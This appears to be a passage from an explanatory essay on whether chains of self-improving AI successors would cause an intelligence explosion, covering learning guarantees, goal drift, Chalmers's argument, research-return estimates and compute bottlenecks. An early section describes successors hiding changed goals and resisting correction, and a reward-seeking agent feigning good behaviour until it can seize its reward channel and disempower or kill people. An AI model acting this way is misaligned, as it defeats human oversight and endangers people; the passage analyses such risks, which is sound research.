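An agent can also damage its ability to learn through changes that each appear to help. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can change the kinds of pattern they can fit. A curve flexible enough to pass through any ten points will fit ten random points perfectly, but it can't reliably predict an eleventh. Similarly, an agent that keeps making itself more flexible to improve its fit to the data it has may memorise that data instead of learning from it.

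They prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn from a limited number of examples only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of every version it could turn itself into. They suggest accepting a change only if it passes two tests:

- It reduces errors on separate data by a set margin.
- It keeps flexibility below a cap that depends on how much data the agent has.

The first test also limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 30%, can't go below 10%, and must fall by at least one percentage point with each change, the agent can make at most 20 changes. In an experiment, an agent without these tests ended with an error score of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that used them.

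The theorem is about a guarantee that holds for any data. Large neural networks already do well on new data without such a guarantee, so an agent that exceeds the limit won't necessarily stop learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept this for a single network but argue that the risk accumulates over hundreds of modifications.

Mistakes in goals can accumulate in the same way. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact, and nobody corrects the failures. After 100 generations, the chance the original goals survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If people corrected nine out of ten failures, the chance would be about 90%.

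A changed goal is especially dangerous because a realistic successor would protect it from correction. A successor more capable than its predecessor may also be better at hiding the change and passing it on to its own successor.

Even a goal that sounds harmless could have this effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an agent that comes to value its reward signal instead of the tasks the signal was meant to reward. Its best plan would be to take control of the mechanism that sends the reward and keep the reward at its maximum forever. People could interrupt this by switching the agent off, so the agent would have a reason to behave well until it had enough power to stop them, and then to disempower or kill them.

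## Would better successors lead to an intelligence explosion?

Even an endless series of better successors need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because the gains may shrink too quickly. If each generation of an AI system is 10% more capable than the last, the 50th successor is about 117 times as capable as the original (1.1⁵⁰). But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, no successor is more than about 21% more capable than the original.

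Capability can also grow without limit but very slowly if the gains shrink with each generation. If the nth generation improves on its predecessor by 10% divided by n, capability is 56% above its starting level after 50 generations and only about four times that level after a million. An intelligence explosion needs gains that stay large and come quickly.

### Chalmers's premise

Good expected an explosion because a machine that surpassed people would also design better machines. Chalmers turns this into an argument by induction, in which each step makes the next one possible:

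1. Someone builds an AI that is more intelligent than its creator and than any person. Call the difference between the AI and its creator δ.
2. An AI that exceeds its creator by at least δ can design a successor that exceeds it by at least δ.
3. So unless something stops them, such as a disaster or a decision not to continue, the AIs will produce a series in which each exceeds the last by at least δ.
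4. After enough steps, there will be an AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Step 2 assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. He regards this as the argument's most crucial assumption, and says it might fail if, for example, the gains halve each time. If 100 steps would be enough, the thesis has to hold for only 100 steps, and only for one kind of system.

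The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose successive systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some measure, each ten times better than the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can defeat the argument, and asks for a measure that fits people's intuitions about intelligence. But few people have any intuition about how many times more intelligent one machine is than another.

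His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The example also equates intelligence with design ability, although people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at designing computers.

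### Returns to research effort

Economic models use software efficiency, the amount of work a system does with a given amount of computing, in place of intelligence because it is easier to measure. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI did all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would let the same hardware run more AI researchers, and they would improve the software further.

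In one example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it requires.

| Outcome | Papers needed for successive doublings | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles out | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months |
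| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2 and 2 months |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Progress accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the next doubling.

Economists summarise this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. Progress can also be very fast for a while even as it slows down. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months.

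The usual equation behind r is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, so r is λ/β.

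When r is greater than 1, the equation predicts infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this prediction comes partly from the form of the equation. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A log A, for example, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated research workforce might be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

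Using published estimates that average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, they also calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although in practice extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years.

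### What is r for AI software?

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers to represent effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the growth in AI companies' staff. It also lists earlier estimates for comparison, including one by Erdil and colleagues (2024) based on chess programs and one from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

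| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess programs |
| Forethought | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with hardware fixed | Several kinds of software, plus judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Image recognition |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Image recognition |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
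| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Language models, mainly the cost of running them |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend below 1. The data are also weak. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas that language researchers borrowed from work on images. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume steady progress.

Using a second method, Ho and Whitfill estimate that each year after 2022, OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold, its staff 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models threefold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96, roughly half their estimate from papers.

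Most estimates also measure how much compute companies need to *train* a model of a given quality. The number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can support depends on how much compute it takes to *run* each one, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

Tadepalli objects to summarising research in a single number, because it implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers. Tadepalli's model has two conditions for an explosion:

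- **Efficiency.** AI has to produce more research from the same computing, on the tasks it can already do. Otherwise the same hardware has to cover more kinds of task without any more AI researchers.
- **Capability.** The share of research tasks that AI can do has to rise quickly enough. Otherwise the tasks that still need people hold everything else back.

Each condition requires its own version of r to be greater than 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development.

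The capability figure may be too high. It is based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and on the assumption that length alone determines whether AI can do a research task. On that assumption, each time the length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs people. But the agents that failed at open research questions had trouble with missing feedback as well as with length, and being able to complete longer tasks might not fix that.

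### Will good ideas become too hard to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

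This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. The Forethought report cites an estimate that r has been about 7 for computing hardware, though that estimate may be too high and counts spending on equipment as well as on people. Chip research could therefore have a high r even while it became much less productive. The chip industry had to find money from elsewhere to hire more researchers, whereas in automated AI research the improvements themselves would supply the extra workers.

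Thorstad's better argument is that r may not stay high for long. A 1960 model predicted that, if population growth kept accelerating, the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted the past well, but growth slowed. Thorstad expects the same of AI, and thinks a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence.

Davidson and Eth agree that r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do. But they see no reason why that limit should be just above the level of the first AI able to do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ after that point. Since effective computing for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress. They estimate a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than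 three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed room for improvement, which nobody has measured.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers's thesis has the same problem of scale. Measuring efficiency by the computing needed for a fixed task avoids this problem, though it doesn't measure intelligence either.

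### Can research speed up without more computing?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so 20 million of them sharing the same data centres might spend most of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. In a standard economic model, doubling the researchers but not the computing would then raise research output by only 26% (2^(1/3)). This divides r by three, which lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their other estimates below 1.

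Whether better successors would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which require computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this in two ways and gets opposite answers. In the main model, research labour replaces computing easily. In the second, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra labour is almost useless without extra computing. Whitfill and Wu say that a lack of data limits both estimates.

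There are also possibilities in between. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula of the following kind, in which K is computing and L is research labour:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2, K stays at 1, and L grows from 1 without limit, output approaches (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting level. A limit like this would rule out endless acceleration, but if progress became 30 times faster, a year's worth would still take only about 12 days.

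Forethought replies that researchers can often learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. It adds that AI researchers might choose experiments better, catch mistakes before running them and stop as soon as the result is clear, and that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs.

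That last reply fails if experiments have to match the size of the newest models. Suppose software becomes ten times more efficient and a company uses the gain to train models that would previously have needed ten times as much computing power. If the company has to test each idea at the new scale, it can't run any more tests than before.

According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a key disagreement is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. If so, past software progress depended on growing hardware, and r would be lower once the hardware stopped growing.

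Training time could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. If each generation took three months, a 10% gain per generation would raise capability by 46% a year, and a doubling per generation would raise it 16-fold a year. Ord shows that however large the improvement per generation, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generations become rapidly shorter.

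*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a physical process in which timing matters just as much. In the first nuclear reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. A small share of the new neutrons emerged after a delay, so the total doubled every two minutes. With the same factor and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Developers could produce each generation faster by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. They could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Training runs can keep getting shorter this way only while research keeps raising efficiency.

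### Can better reasoning make up for missing data?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall argues that an agent can't improve its predictions indefinitely by rewriting itself, because predictions also depend on data. For example, a random poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and halving that takes about 4,000 voters. A better program can't get the same improvement from the original 1,000 answers alone.

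The limit is real, but it applies unevenly. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a foundation model, so models could probably learn much more from existing data. Some tasks, such as chess and mathematics, also need very little new information about the world.

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. They point out that mathematics and programming already rely more on attempts that models generate themselves. Biology may continue to depend on slow and expensive experiments. AI research is closer to programming, because an AI can change the training code and measure the result. Those measurements require computing power, so the amount of data available for AI research depends largely on how much computing power there is.

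Benthall's argument is therefore more convincing about some abilities than others. A system might become far better at designing software but still not predict next year's elections much better than people can.

### Do hard problems rule out an explosion?

Chalmers expects researchers to improve on the first human-level AI because they will probably have built it with an extendible method, one that is easy to improve. In a 2012 reply, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that an explosion would need a method of improvement that extends without end, and that Chalmers had not shown that such a method exists.

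Complexity theory, the study of how much computing it takes to solve a problem, gives a reason to doubt that better successors would lead to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky describes the argument without endorsing it. For many interesting problems, each small gain in performance seems to need several times as much computing. If w units of work bring only log w units of improvement, a million units of work bring about 20 units of improvement (using base-2 logarithms). Reinvesting those 20 units brings the total work to 1,000,020, whose logarithm is still about 20, so the reinvestment adds almost no further improvement.

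In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reply to McDermott that an AI doesn't need a method of improving endlessly to outperform people. Human abilities are finite, so a finite number of improvements could be enough. This is a good reply if an explosion only requires AI to far surpass people, but it doesn't show that progress would be quick or would continue for long after that point. Alexander's theorem doesn't undermine the reply, since it sets no limit on how long a line of successors can last.

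The complexity argument became weaker in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time to solve. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each offering three options, can all hold at once. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI proved the hypothesis false and that a computer has checked the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after a Claude model found the main algorithm without human help.

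Suppose, for illustration, that an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and a new one takes 2^√n. The actual new algorithms may be much slower.

| Method | Largest problem in 2⁴⁰ steps | Largest problem with twice the steps | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ steps | 40 | 41 | 2.5% |
| 2^√n steps | 1,600 | 1,681 | 5% |

Doubling the computing still brings a small gain, but changing the method makes the largest solvable problem 40 times bigger. Reaching that size with the old method would have taken 2¹⁵⁶⁰ times as much computing. The argument from logarithms depends on the method staying the same, while recursive self-improvement is about finding new methods. The refutation also shows that a widely used assumption about what is hard can be wrong, and that AI can discover this.

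Whether P equals NP is an open question, so the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT may grow faster than n², n³ or any other fixed power of the problem's size, n. Answering that question wouldn't settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Even with a method that takes n³ steps, doubling the computing increases the size of the largest solvable problem by only 26%. And many improvements to AI software, such as training the same model with less computing, don't require solving the hardest cases of any problem.

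### What each forecast depends on

Forethought's case for an explosion, like Chan and colleagues', depends on r being above 1 after AI takes over research on fixed hardware. Nobody has measured r under those conditions, because companies have increased their hardware and research staff at the same time. Tadepalli's result depends most on how quickly AI is becoming more efficient at tasks it can already do. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulations produce an explosion.

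The argument that computing will hold research back depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments, which is disputed. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Benthall's forecast depends on how heavily further progress relies on new observations of the world. McDermott's depends on how long AI systems can keep finding better methods, and Thorstad's on how quickly r falls as software improves. Data from before AI automates its own research can provide little evidence about either of these last two.
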